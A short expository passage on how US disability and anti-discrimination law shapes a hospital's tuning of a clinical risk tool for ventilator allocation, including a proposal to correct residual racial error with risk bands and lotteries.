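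Disability law gives hospitals more freedom in the search. Under the ADA, people without disabilities cannot claim that a hospital discriminated against them because they aren't disabled, and both the ADA and Section 504 sometimes require a hospital to change its rules for disabled patients. A hospital can therefore openly choose the setting under which it treats 20 disabled patients over the one under which it treats 10.

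The hardest case is a racial error that remains after the hospital has corrected every measurement it can. Adding points by race might remove the error but would very likely be unlawful. The hospital could instead group patients into risk bands at least as wide as the known error and hold a lottery within each band. If the tool overstates some patients' risk by eight percentage points, a band from 20% to 28% would give a patient with a predicted risk of 28% the same chance of a ventilator as one at 20%.
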